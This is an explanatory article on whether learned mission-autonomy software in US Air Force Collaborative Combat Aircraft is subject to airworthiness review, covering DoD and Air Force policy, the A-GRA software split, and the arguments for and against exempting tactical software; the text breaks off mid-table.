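# Does Learned Mission Autonomy in Uncrewed Combat Jets Fall Outside Airworthiness Review?

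## What does an airworthiness review examine, and what is mission autonomy?

An airworthiness review is the engineering examination of an aircraft design before an air force lets it fly. Reviewers look at the structure, engines, flight controls, electronics and software, and decide whether the aircraft can take off, fly and land without undue danger to people or property. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration runs the civil version and the armed services run their own.

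In a crewed fighter the pilot decides where to fly, when to turn into an opponent and when to shoot, and the service checks the pilot's judgment through training and evaluation. Uncrewed combat jets move some of those decisions into software. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) have one layer of software that flies the jet and another, from a separate supplier, that makes tactical decisions. Engineers can build the tactical layer by training a model instead of writing rules. Whether airworthiness review covers that layer is disputed.

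### Safe flight and combat success

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), issued that December as Instruction 5030.61 to replace a 2013 directive, defines an air system configuration as airworthy if it can "safely attain, sustain, and complete flight in accordance with approved usage limits." A configuration is one exact combination of hardware and software, so an approval does not extend to every aircraft of the same name. Usage limits include top speed, maximum weight and the hardest turn the airframe may make, and the approval does not apply beyond them.

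The definition does not include combat effectiveness. A fighter can be airworthy even if its radar never finds a target, but not if it sheds panels at high speed. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021) defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, so deliberately shooting down an enemy aircraft is not one. It uses "mission" to mean the profiles an aircraft flies, with their duration and severity, mainly because these wear out the structure. An airworthiness engineer who asks about the mission therefore wants to know how many hard turns the wing will take, not whom the aircraft is fighting.

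The mission still matters to the review. The Department of Defense now defines an airworthiness assessment as an independent technical evaluation of an air system "for its intended mission," a phrase missing from the definition in its *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2013). The wording of the definition of airworthiness did not change. An air system includes the control station and any weapons the aircraft will employ, as well as the airframe, and the US Air Force counts the installed software for navigation, fire control and weapons delivery as part of the air vehicle. Reviewers can therefore examine tactical equipment, but they do so with safe flight in mind.

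### From plan to approval

The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), an April 2025 policy directive, requires every air system that the department owns, leases, operates, uses, designs or modifies to be assessed and approved before it first flies for the department. If a timely assessment or approval is not feasible, commanders may still carry out the mission while taking prudent measures against the risk.

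The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), a June 2022 instruction amended in April 2024, sets out the steps. The service published a newer edition on 30 June 2025, according to the *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a list of current documents kept by the consulting firm Dayton Aerospace. As a result, different officials may now be responsible for some of the sign-offs described below.

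The aircraft program's chief engineer begins with an airworthiness plan. It describes the aircraft and its intended use, the source of the evidence, the earlier approvals the program can rely on, and the new ones it needs. The technical airworthiness authority, an independent official, must approve the plan before the service awards the contract. Most programs need several approvals in sequence, some for flight tests and then one for full operational use. A change to an existing aircraft first requires a decision on whether the change affects airworthiness.

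The next step is to set the certification basis, which lists what this particular design must satisfy. Each entry has a criterion, a standard and a method of compliance. In a made-up example, the criterion could be that the aircraft stays controllable after a hydraulic pump fails. The standard would set how much control must remain, and the method might be a rig test on the ground followed by a flight test. The authority must approve the certification basis too, preferably before the system requirements review early in development, as well as any later revision.

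The chief engineer then writes a compliance report that matches evidence to each entry. Engineers state whether the data show compliance. If they do not, the chief engineer identifies the hazard, rates its risk and proposes operating limits to reduce it. Specialists working for the technical airworthiness authority make their own findings, and the authority approves the report after hearing from an Airworthiness Board of senior engineers.

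An aircraft that fails a criterion may still fly, but the program manager must either eliminate the hazard or find an official with enough authority to accept the risk. Engineers rate that risk by combining the severity of the possible mishap with its probability. If the pump test went badly, the program could redesign the plumbing, restrict the flying or ask a senior official to accept the risk. The technical airworthiness authority must coordinate on serious and high risks before anyone accepts them, and the four-star commander of Air Force Materiel Command must also coordinate on high risks.

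The Department of the Air Force's April 2024 amendment reduced the number of these decisions to save time. Previously, a program could face several rounds of formal risk acceptance during testing. The amendment replaced them with a single acceptance of the design's inherent risks before first flight, followed by a final one for the type certificate. Between the two, test officials manage the risks of test flying while airworthiness engineers continue their assessments to "inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign." As a result, an aircraft can fly a long test program while engineers are still working out how far it complies.

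After the authority receives the compliance report and proof of risk acceptance, it issues the approval, often with operating limits. The program manager then certifies that each aircraft matches the approved configuration and is in condition to fly.

The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) describes two kinds of approval. A military type certificate is for a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. Any remaining serious or high risk is evidence that the design does not, although the authority may still issue the certificate. A military flight release is for a design that falls short. It imposes restrictions and expires on a set date or at an event such as the end of a test program. Developmental flight tests always need a release, even if the basic aircraft already has a type certificate, and the release normally confines the flying to approved test plans.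 When there is a compelling military need, the authority can also, by exception, grant a special release for an air system whose overall compliance has not been determined.

A jet in flight test thus has an airworthiness approval in a weaker sense than a mature aircraft in a squadron. The Air Force can also use a release to put an aircraft into operational use if the authority has not granted a type certificate.

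### Who decides

The commander of Air Force Materiel Command is the Air Force's overall airworthiness authority and designates the technical airworthiness authority to lead the assessments. The technical authority is the Director of Engineering and Technical Management/Services at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center.

The Department of Defense requires the airworthiness office to be independent enough of acquisition programs and operational influence to make objective assessments. A program manager must deliver an aircraft on time and within budget, and must also obtain its approval. The program's chief engineer writes the compliance report, so if the program also judged that report, it would be reviewing its own work under deadline pressure. Operational commanders have a different reason to press for approval, since they want the aircraft.

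The authority's independence is limited in practice because it can delegate approvals, including to the aircraft programs' chief engineers. Under the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025), a memorandum valid for at most a year, the center's chief engineers could sign flight releases for test modifications that complied with the handbook. Non-compliant modifications went to the center's director of engineering. However, delegates must report on their approvals every year, and the authority audits how programs follow the process.

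### What the handbook covers

Most of the criteria in a certification basis come from MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), which applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft with fixed or rotary wings. The handbook is guidance and cannot be cited as a requirement, but a criterion binds a program once it is in that program's certification basis. The department updates the handbook through change notices and issued the ninth in November 2024.

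The first three sections of *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* are preliminaries, and the last contains notes. The other 17 are grouped roughly as follows, only for convenience.

| Area | Sections of MIL-HDBK-516C |
|---|---|
| Airframe and flight | 5 Structures; 6 Flight technology; 7 Propulsion; 8 Air vehicle subsystems; 19 Materials |
| Electronics and software | 10 Diagnostics systems; 11 Avionics; 12 Electrical system; 13 Electromagnetic environmental effects; 15 Computer systems and software |
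| People and loads | 9 Crew systems; 18 Passenger safety; 20 Air transportability, airdrop, mission and test equipment, and cargo safety |
| Weapons | 17 Armaments and stores integration |
| Whole-aircraft disciplines | 4 Systems engineering; 14 System safety; 16 Maintenance |

The handbook is organized by engineering discipline, so the lack of a section on tactics doesn't by itself mean that tactical programs fall outside review. A tactical program is still software in an aircraft's computer. Air Force engineers have raised the subject of learned software under Section 15.

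### Aircraft with nobody on board

Uncrewed aircraft also go through airworthiness review. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the risk of losing an aircrew may not apply to them. Programs must still identify the risks to people on the ground, other personnel, equipment, property and the environment, and officials at the right level must accept those risks. The list does not name other aircraft, but any ordinary reading of it includes a collision with a crewed fighter flying a few hundred feet away, because the fighter is equipment with personnel inside it.

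The depth of the review depends mostly on the aircraft's size. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020) sorts uncrewed aircraft into five groups by weight and allows a simpler assessment for the three lightest. Groups 4 and 5, which begin at 1,320 pounds, follow the standard process. An aircraft in these groups can use the simpler assessment only if it would cost less than $1 million to replace and the approval is for flight testing alone. A jet-powered combat aircraft costs many times that. The process excludes guided munitions, which the service defines as systems designed to be non-recoverable, so it covers a jet that returns to land but not a cruise missile. The approval covers the control station as well as the aircraft.

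### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The CCA program is the Air Force's effort to field uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed fighters. The jets are meant to carry weapons or sensors and be cheap enough that the service can buy many and risk losing some. A human gives a jet a task, and its software determines how to carry it out. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A both first flew in the second half of 2025. The service treats the tactical software as a separate product from the aircraft, so one company can supply the jet and another the software.

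Flight autonomy is the aircraft maker's software that performs the primary flight functions and keeps the aircraft within its limits. Mission autonomy is the separately supplied software that makes tactical decisions about where to fly in formation, how to maneuver against an opponent, and which target to pursue.

Suppose the pilot of the lead fighter orders a CCA, over a data link, to hold position off the lead's wing. The order doesn't specify rudder or throttle settings. Mission autonomy uses the positions and velocities of both aircraft to pick a point for the CCA to fly to, say 500 feet to the right of the lead and 300 feet behind. That point moves, so the software keeps estimating where it will be in the next few seconds and works out the heading, speed and altitude that will bring the CCA there. If the lead turns right, into the CCA, mission autonomy must choose whether to slow down,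 drop below or cross to the other side.

Mission autonomy sends its request to flight autonomy through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), an interface that the government owns and defines. Flight autonomy compares the request with what the aircraft can safely do. If the requested turn would overstress the wing or bring the jet close to a stall, flight autonomy flies a gentler one. It then converts the request into a bank angle, a pitch rate and a thrust setting. Its control laws use these to calculate how far each control surface must move, and actuators move the surfaces. Sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the inner part of this loop repeats many times a second.

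Suppose mission autonomy picks a point 50 feet from the lead instead of 500. The speed is normal, and the turn is gentle enough not to strain the wing. Flight autonomy can meet its own specification and still fly the jet accurately to that dangerous point, unless its designers have also given it the lead's position and a minimum distance to keep.

### Learned behavior

Engineers can write mission autonomy, such as formation-keeping, as rules and equations, and a single product can mix such rules with learned behavior. Learned behavior comes from training a model on data or simulated experience. For tactics, the usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains the software through scored runs in a simulator.

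What the software learns is a policy, a function that takes in the current situation and puts out an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the scoring rule, or reward. For the formation task they might subtract points for every foot between the jet and its assigned position, subtract a few more for fuel, and subtract a great many for coming too close to the lead. Training looks for the weights, written θ, that make the expected total score as large as possible:

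J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, E is the average over many simulated flights, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The weights start out random, so the jet wanders. After each batch of flights, the training program changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. It repeats this over a very large number of simulated flights. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and load the policy onto the aircraft.

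No one wrote down what the jet should do when the lead aircraft turns toward it. The engineers specified a score, and the search produced the response. They may have set too low a penalty for flying close to the lead, or the simulated leads may never have turned that sharply. In either case the policy will still produce some action, and the source code doesn't show which one.

In hand-written software, a reviewer can find the line containing a rule such as "if the distance to the lead is under 300 feet, slow down," trace it to a requirement, and test it on both sides of the 300-foot mark. A neural network's code is short and specifies only how to multiply and add. Two policies can run identical code and fly quite differently because their weights differ. No single weight stands for a distance or a maneuver, and retraining can change all the weights at once.

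Testing every possible situation is impractical. If a policy takes in 20 measurements and each could have just ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible situations, and a computer that ran a million of them a second would need about three million years. Hand-written software faces just as many situations, but its branches sort them into groups that the program treats alike, so a tester can sample each group and use the results to argue that the program handles the rest correctly. A trained network has no ready-made groups for a tester to sample.

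The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) draws a similar contrast. It describes traditional aircraft software as having a finite set of pre-programmed states and behaviors with expected outcomes, which helps make it predictable. Learning algorithms lose that predictability, and the usual testing and analysis may not be enough to verify them. The paper also calls such software non-deterministic, which is slightly imprecise because a network with frozen weights will normally give the same output for the same input. The difficulty is predicting its output for an input that nobody has tested.

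The US Air Force found that learned designs typically do not meet all the verification expectations in section 15 of the handbook. It therefore advises programs to talk to airworthiness specialists early if their learned software supports a safety-critical function, one whose failure would lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap. These programs may need special architectures and their own tailored standards, but the guidance does not ban learned designs.

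## Why is tactical software said to lie outside airworthiness, and who objects?

The US Air Force expects to change a CCA's tactics far more often than the aircraft itself, because opponents adapt to a maneuver once they have seen it and the software then needs a new one. Each new version changes the approved configuration, which raises the question of whether engineers must reassess the jet. People who want to leave tactical software out of the review reply that the engineers have already approved the part that flies the aircraft, which has not changed.

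### Updating tactics in days

Aircraft makers have a practical reason to keep tactical software separate from safety-critical functions. Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen*, an article about the Swedish company Saab's fighter, reports that when one central computer runs the software for many of an aircraft's systems, even a minor code change could affect a safety-critical function. The maker therefore often has to recertify, which adds time and cost to a small upgrade.

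The Air Force wants to work much faster than that. Houston Cantwell's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (2026) reports on a February 2026 symposium where Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the CCA, described a cycle in which crews fly with the software, criticize it, send off fixes and have an improved version the next day. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a web page promoting the interface standard, advertises software swaps between aircraft types in hours instead of months, and tactical updates that reach the whole uncrewed fleet at once.

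The Air Force's plan for buying the software also depends on being able to replace it easily. In June 2026 the service ordered production of both CCA designs and put six companies in a pool of mission autonomy suppliers, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The service plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, but it can license software from any of the six over six years, and it pays the full fee only if the product meets operators' needs. Six suppliers and two aircraft make 12 possible combinations, not counting updates. If each combination and each update needed its own certification basis, compliance report and approval, the competition would be very hard to run.

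### How A-GRA divides the work

According to the US Air Force briefing *Air Dominance Architectures* (14 May 2025), the aircraft maker builds an A-GRA-compliant vehicle with its flight autonomy, and a mission autonomy company writes compliant software for "tactical and mission level functions." The aircraft maker then integrates that software into its vehicle, so the company that knows the airframe still handles the combined product.

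In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force's acquisition executive for fighters and advanced aircraft, described flight autonomy as the parts "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software." Jensen called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat." Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reported that a consortium including the Air Force developed the standard's interfaces, its reference code and a kit that mission autonomy companies use to build particular behaviors.

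Public descriptions of A-GRA do not list the messages that cross the interface, but accounts of test flights give some idea of them. When a human orders a takeoff, mission autonomy passes the order to the flight software, which carries it out. DefenseScoop's *Air Force begins testing mission autonomy package for CCA prototypes* reported that in February 2026 an operator on the ground sent a YFQ-42A a series of commands through Collins's software. Information also has to travel the other way, because software that chooses a formation position needs the locations of both aircraft. General Atomics said that the same flight showed reliable data exchange between Collins's software and the aircraft's mission systems.

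The boundary between the two layers is less clear. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) white paper *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) compares the levels of an autonomous aircraft to army ranks. The general makes mission decisions, the lieutenant plans paths and trajectories to carry them out, and the private executes the movement through feedback control. Choosing a target is the general's job and moving a rudder is the private's, while formation flying falls in the middle because it mostly consists of planning trajectories. AIAA notes that engineers have no universally accepted way to define the layers or to pinpoint where autonomous decisions happen.

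Companies have drawn the line in different places. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes a 2024 demonstration in which Anduril's mission autonomy arranged four small jets into a defensive patrol. When the operator sent one to intercept a simulated Chinese fighter, the other three moved to fill the gap. In its Beacon test program, by contrast, Northrop Grumman supplies the basic navigation and teaming capabilities and lets partner companies add more specialized mission functions, according to Janes. Beacon uses a converted aircraft with a safety pilot aboard and isn't a CCA, but it shows that the software for flying with other aircraft doesn't have to be in the replaceable layer.

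The May 2025 briefing also covers a companion standard for sensors, processors and displays, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture. The standard breaks up what the service calls "black boxes," closed units that only the original supplier can modify, into software modules with government-owned interfaces. According to the briefing, the Agile Mission Suite will provide "strong isolation between safety/flight-critical and mission-critical components" so that aircraft can receive rapid software updates. In aircraft computing, isolation generally means that a fault in one program can't corrupt another program's memory or use up its processing time. For A-GRA, the briefing instead lists benefits that include open interfaces, a marketplace of suppliers and smaller airworthiness impacts.

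### The argument in four steps

The reasoning for keeping tactical software outside airworthiness review is scattered across definitions, briefings and interviews. Put together in its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. Airworthiness covers only safe flight.
2. Tactical choices are not safety-of-flight functions.
3. Certified flight software contains whatever the tactical software asks for.
4. Other reviews judge targeting and weapons.

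Airworthiness review is limited to safe flight because the Department of Defense's definition of airworthiness leaves out combat effectiveness. A CCA that turns the wrong way in a dogfight and gets shot down has failed in combat, but its wings, engine and controls worked. An air force does not withdraw a fighter's approval because a pilot made a bad tactical decision, and it qualifies pilots through a separate process. If mission autonomy is the pilot in the seat, as Jensen put it, its tactical judgment would also belong in a separate process.

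On this argument, tactical software chooses between flights that the aircraft can perform safely, such as passing an enemy fighter on the left or the right, or chasing the nearer bomber or the farther one. Losing the software need not endanger the jet either. If it froze, flight autonomy could hold the aircraft level and fly a preset route home. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* that Anduril has replaced one company's mission autonomy with another's during a flight. Tactical software would then be like a radar, which can fail without making a fighter unairworthy.

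Containment handles dangerous requests. Flight autonomy already makes a turn gentler if it would overstress the wing. Engineers can apply the same principle to speed, altitude and airspace boundaries through run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the controller breaks a stated limit.

If containment works, reviewers have a much easier job. They can feed flight autonomy a wide range of requests, including absurd ones, and check that the aircraft always stays within its limits, whereas they can't test a learned policy in every situation it might meet. A convincing result would hold for any tactical software, including versions not yet written, so the Air Force could certify the flight software once and change the tactics as often as it liked.

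Decisions to attack have their own safeguards. Lawyers review weapons, operational testers assess whether a system works in combat, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. In Anduril's 2024 demonstration, the interceptor fired its simulated shot only after the human operator gave permission. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Greg Search (2026), an Air Force major and the first of the service's pilots to operate a CCA, expects that an agent could one day control a CCA from engine start to the return to base, except for target selection and weapon employment. An airworthiness engineer who specializes in flight controls has no particular skill in telling a bomber from an airliner, so a second review of targeting would add delay and little expertise.

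If all of this holds, a new version of the tactical software changes nothing that the certification basis covers, and the existing approval stands. The argument depends heavily on containment, which lets an advocate admit that some tactical choices are hazardous and still argue that flight autonomy will block them. If flight autonomy can't detect a particular hazard, the advocate has to rely on the claim that tactical choices don't affect safety of flight.

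### Fewer reviews or none

Some people conclude from separation that fewer changes will need airworthiness review, or that each change will need less retesting. Others make the stronger claim that tactical software needs no airworthiness review at all.

In its May 2025 briefing, the Air Force claims only that A-GRA "Minimizes Airworthiness impacts to deploy new capability." Minimizing the impacts still leaves some in place, and the briefing does not describe any class of software as exempt. A 2026 briefing, the US Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, includes "Tailored Airworthiness" and "Risk tolerant flight test" in a list of acquisition practices. Tailoring adapts the review to the aircraft but does not remove it. However, both items appear under the heading for air vehicles, which leaves open how reviewers treat mission autonomy.

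Officials who spoke about separation in 2026 mostly talked about speed and competition. In the US Air Force's February press release, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Helfrich said the service could rapidly send the best algorithms to any compliant aircraft, whichever company wrote them. The director of the office that manages the architecture said it would let the service "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet." According to Cantwell, Helfrich's distinction between the two kinds of autonomy at that month's symposium also supported the point that the Air Force can update or swap mission autonomy without touching the safety-critical flight controls. Leaving the flight controls unchanged doesn't settle whether the new tactical code needs its own airworthiness check.

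Suppliers emphasize the same advantages. Ryan Bunge of Collins credited the open design for the "rapid integration" of its software onto the General Atomics jet, and Jason Levin of Anduril praised the program's speed, constant competition and modularity. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said the company needs only weeks to integrate its software with a new aircraft. In these remarks, none of them claimed that the software can skip airworthiness review.

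The strong claim appears mainly in the press, and the clearest case concerns a crewed fighter. In 2025 Saab flew its Gripen E with Centaur, a learned air combat agent from the defense company Helsing. Helsing says its training system gives Centaur decades of simulated combat experience in as little as 24 hours, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. Saab test pilot Marcus Wandt, who flew with Centaur, said it took less than half a year to go from defining the scenario to the test flight.

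AIN's *Sweden Demonstrates AI Air Combat* (2025) reported that the Gripen's segregated avionics let Saab insert mission software without affecting flight-critical software, "negating the need for expensive and time-consuming clearance testing." Taken literally, this wording, which is the reporter's, means that a learned agent can go into a fighter with no clearance testing. European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025) concluded more narrowly that the aircraft could fly with Centaur outside military test ranges and that Saab needed no experimental aircraft for the trials.

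Saab makes a more careful claim in *Innovations built to last*, which says that separating the two kinds of function lets the company upgrade mission functions without retesting the safety-critical ones. An engineer could accept this and still demand thorough tests of the new mission function.

Similarly, Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote of the CCA that Shield AI and Collins can update their software "without worrying about the safety of the aircraft itself," since the flight software is already settled and the interfaces are standard. In its report on the mid-flight switch, the magazine wrote that separating this software from the flight software allows frequent updates without worry about jeopardizing the aircraft's basic safety and airworthiness. Neither sentence quotes an official, and both are predictions that updates won't make the aircraft unsafe, not claims that nobody needs to check.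 The statements from Air Force officials described here don't make that stronger claim either.

Some of the same officials treat mission autonomy's safety around other aircraft as unproven. Jensen compared the software to a student pilot and listed the basics it must master first: "Can you stay in your space? Can you fly? Can you avoid other aircraft?" According to Cantwell, the symposium panel also argued that every crew in a large strike force must be able to trust the uncrewed jets to stay in their assigned blocks of airspace and keep their distance. A sponsored article in Breaking Defense (2026) for Northrop Grumman, one of the six suppliers, calls for advances in AI predictability and verification so that autonomous aircraft can respond to unpredictable threats while keeping safely clear of crewed ones.

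### The objection: purpose is not hazard

The objection concerns how the architecture sorts functions. It assigns formation flying, maneuver and targeting to mission autonomy because their purpose is to win a fight. Safety engineers would instead ask what happens if each function goes wrong, because a function with a tactical purpose can still destroy an aircraft.

Formation flying is the clearest case, since a CCA can stay within all its own limits and still fly into its lead. Classifying formation-keeping as a tactical function does not make that collision less likely. A CCA 500 feet away that drifts toward the lead at 100 feet per second, or about 60 knots, reaches it in five seconds, which leaves little time to intervene. A monitor that checks only speed, bank and structural load would not correct the drift.

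Maneuver raises the same problem. A policy that has learned to gain an advantage by diving may take the jet out of its assigned altitude block and into one where a friendly pilot expects clear air. The choice of target also matters to flight safety because it determines where the jet will go. If the quickest route to an enemy aircraft runs through a friendly formation, a policy that gives too little weight to separation may take it. A person who approves the missile shot at the end of the pursuit may not have examined the route.

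People who raise this objection can accept that the software is well isolated. Isolation prevents a fault in the mission program from damaging the flight program, but it does not block an instruction to fly to a dangerous point. That instruction is a valid message from a program working as built, and the interface exists to deliver such messages.

The objection is more serious for learned behavior. Retraining can change all of a network's weights at once, so an update meant to improve an attack might also change how the jet behaves when its lead aircraft turns toward it. Tests of the previous version are then weaker evidence about the new one. Daily updates leave little time for new tests, and an update sent to the entire fleet at once would spread any mistake to every jet.

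On this account, each group of reviewers could do its job well without anyone certifying that the learned tactical behavior is safe enough for a crew to fly beside. Airworthiness engineers approve the flight software. Program staff confirm that the mission software complies with A-GRA, and operators judge whether its tactics are any good. Lawyers and weapons officials look at the use of force.

### Who has made the case

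A search found no published critic of the CCA who makes this whole objection. Several writers have made parts of it, and Search is the closest to the program.

In the fall of 2025, Search sat ready to take control during the first live flight that used the autonomy core on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a defined area of the map, deciding for itself which way to turn. This is among the simplest tasks in tactical flying, but the agent turned in an inappropriate direction. Search then commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible midair collision. Nothing in Search's account suggests that the jet exceeded its airframe's limits.

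Search draws general lessons that fit the objection. The same agent that saves a fighter pilot by distracting an opponent "may cause a friendly midair collision." A bug in the newest software version can make an agent err even after long, flawless training. Search also warns that a task's difficulty for an agent may have little to do with its difficulty for a person. For example, an agent trained for one mission in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area with another shape.

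*A Rulebook for Surprises* nevertheless proposes a manual for operators, and Search does not ask for airworthiness review of the agent. The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the human supervisor can spare. Search wants it to cover many aircraft types so that a software change does not require amending each aircraft's own manual. Search therefore shares the Air Force's wish for quick updates, and also sees surprising behavior as part of an agent's value. The article is good evidence that tactical software can create a flight hazard, but it does not call for more certification.

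A June 2025 AIAA paper challenges the engineering premise more directly. It identifies a gap in knowledge about how to design the levels of an autonomous system so that engineers can swap and verify them while maintaining safety. A-GRA is meant to provide such swappable levels. The paper adds that a system built from many autonomous components can behave in ways that nobody predicted from the components alone, and that existing safety processes focus on failures, which makes them harder to apply to interactions between a system and its surroundings. Wes Ryan, a co-leader of the task force that wrote the paper, is Northrop Grumman's fellow for the airworthiness of autonomy and AI, so the doubts come partly from inside the industry.

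AIAA also states that mission-critical autonomous systems share many of the high assurance needs of safety-critical ones. Critics could quote this, but the paper's examples are deep-space probes and reconnaissance drones, where the main worry is losing an expensive mission or its data. The paper covers aerospace autonomy in general, mostly in single vehicles, and does not argue that the CCA escapes review.

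Some military regulators outside the United States define airworthiness more broadly. In guidance on STANAG 4671, a NATO airworthiness standard for uncrewed aircraft, Australia's defence aviation safety authority (DASA) warns that the standard does not cover sense-and-avoid (the ability to detect other aircraft and keep clear of them) or the aircraft's specific military role. DASA says Australian defence normally considers both part of initial airworthiness, so the certification basis must address them. On this view, avoiding other aircraft is part of airworthiness whatever the purpose of the flight.

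In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) tells applicants who want to use machine learning on a certified air system to raise a formal certification review item for it to agree. *Certification of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, an Indian paper, goes further by proposing a Defence AI Aviation Certification Authority to oversee AI across the air force and defence uncrewed systems. It finds that India has no structured route for certifying AI in aviation, particularly in safety-critical and mission-critical uses. Of the published proposals found, this is the closest to creating a certifier for tactical software, though it addresses India's institutions and not the CCA.

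There are also doubts about the tests that might fill the gap. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) pointed out that test pilots' rating scales assume a human at the controls and measure how person and machine perform together. Nobody has yet developed a scale for testing aircraft with AI systems. If that is right, a test team can flight-test learned software and still lack an agreed way to grade it.

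The nearest published argument about targeting comes from lawyers. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* examines American combat software under the law of armed conflict. It notes that the Air Force's government-owned framework separates mission autonomy from particular airframes, and concludes that the software layer is uniquely important for legal compliance because the hardware provides only the physical platform. This is consistent with the critics' view that mission autonomy deserves scrutiny in its own right. But the paper is about whether attacks are lawful, and a collision between two friendly jets would not ordinarily raise a question under the law of armed conflict.

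## Do US airworthiness rules exempt mission software?

The argument for separating mission software from airworthiness review begins with the definition of airworthiness as safe flight. That definition doesn't specify which parts of the aircraft reviewers can skip. The Air Force addresses that in a glossary and a screening test for changes, and neither exempts mission software. But under the screening test, an official can find that a particular change has nothing to do with airworthiness, which ends the review.

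### What counts as part of the aircraft

The US Air Force defines an air vehicle in its glossary as including the installed hardware and software for a long list of functions. The list includes "applications software," fire control, armament, weapons delivery and reconnaissance, and ends with "all other installed equipment." Mission autonomy running on a CCA's computer is applications software on any ordinary reading, and the final phrase would cover it even if someone disputed that label.

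The glossary also treats a change to software or mission usage as a modification, like a change to hardware. It defines software as computer instructions together with the "computer data definitions" that the hardware needs to compute or control something. A supplier would have a weak argument if it claimed that a neural network's weights are only data and that retraining therefore leaves the software unchanged. The network can't produce an action without its weights, and new weights that make the jet fly better improve its performance.

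The Department of the Air Force exempts some flying from its own airworthiness approval. The 2022 edition of DAFI 62-601, the instruction that governs the process, lists six special situations: commercial transport flights, the Civil Air Patrol, Air Force aero clubs, and aircraft belonging to other services, other government agencies or foreign countries. Each exemption depends on who owns or operates the aircraft, not on the purpose of its software. In all other cases, the department presumed that modifications "typically require execution of the airworthiness process" and therefore required an assessment of every change in configuration, usage, operating envelope or service life.

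Mission software is subject to that assessment because it is part of the air vehicle, but being part of the vehicle does not by itself trigger further review. A radio knob is also part of the air vehicle, and changing its color would not require repeating a flight test.

### The screening test

The U.S. Air Force's current test is Airworthiness Bulletin 120B, *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024). It applies to permanent and temporary changes to any air system that already has an Air Force approval.

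Engineers first decide whether the change is airworthiness-related, meaning that someone must verify compliance with at least one criterion in MIL-HDBK-516 or another suitable set of criteria. They go through the handbook subsection by subsection and must ignore whether the verification is already planned or complete. Otherwise, a program could run its tests early and then report that it had nothing left to verify.

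The U.S. Air Force notes in a footnote that a change may be airworthiness-related even if it doesn't affect an item's form, fit, function or interfaces. Under A-GRA, new software that uses the same interfaces as the software it replaces therefore still needs its own airworthiness screening.

A change counts as unrelated to airworthiness if it calls for new verification only under the handbook's sections on systems engineering (Section 4) or system safety (Section 14). The Air Force gives no reason for this exclusion in the bulletin. The most likely reason is that almost any change involves some engineering management and some hazard analysis, so counting those sections would make nearly every change airworthiness-related.

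The exclusion affects mission autonomy more than it affects a fuel pump. A pump failure is a hazard under the handbook's section on subsystems as well as under system safety. But a formation policy can work as built and still fly too close to the lead aircraft, with no failed part. An engineer could connect that hazard to a criterion in another section, such as flight technology, avionics, crew systems, or computer systems and software, but would have to recognize that the criterion applies.

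Under an earlier version of the test, in the U.S. Air Force's *Determining Reportability of Modifications* (2011), engineers considered whether a change affected existing safety hazards or created new ones. Doing either strongly indicated that the change affected airworthiness. Under Bulletin 120B, engineers consider hazards only after they have decided that a change is related.

At that second stage, they look for credible hazards under each applicable subsection, once more leaving out the two excluded sections, and rate the risk of each. If the worst risk is serious or high, the top two of four levels, the change is reportable. (A separate rule makes some substitutions of metal parts reportable, which doesn't concern software.)

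The rating uses unmitigated risk, so engineers can't assume that a test or analysis will go well if it hasn't happened when the modification begins. But they may count compliance data that a recognized airworthiness authority has already approved. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of environmental tests on a part that it previously approved for another aircraft type.

A program could use this allowance to make the containment argument, claiming that new tactical software poses little risk because the flight autonomy's protections already have approved compliance data. This is sound if those protections address the hazard in question. But approved evidence that the flight software won't overstress the wing does little to show that the aircraft will keep a safe distance from others.

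The screening has three possible results.

| Result | What the program must produce | Who normally approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A description of the change, an assertion that it is unrelated to airworthiness, and a signature | A delegated official |
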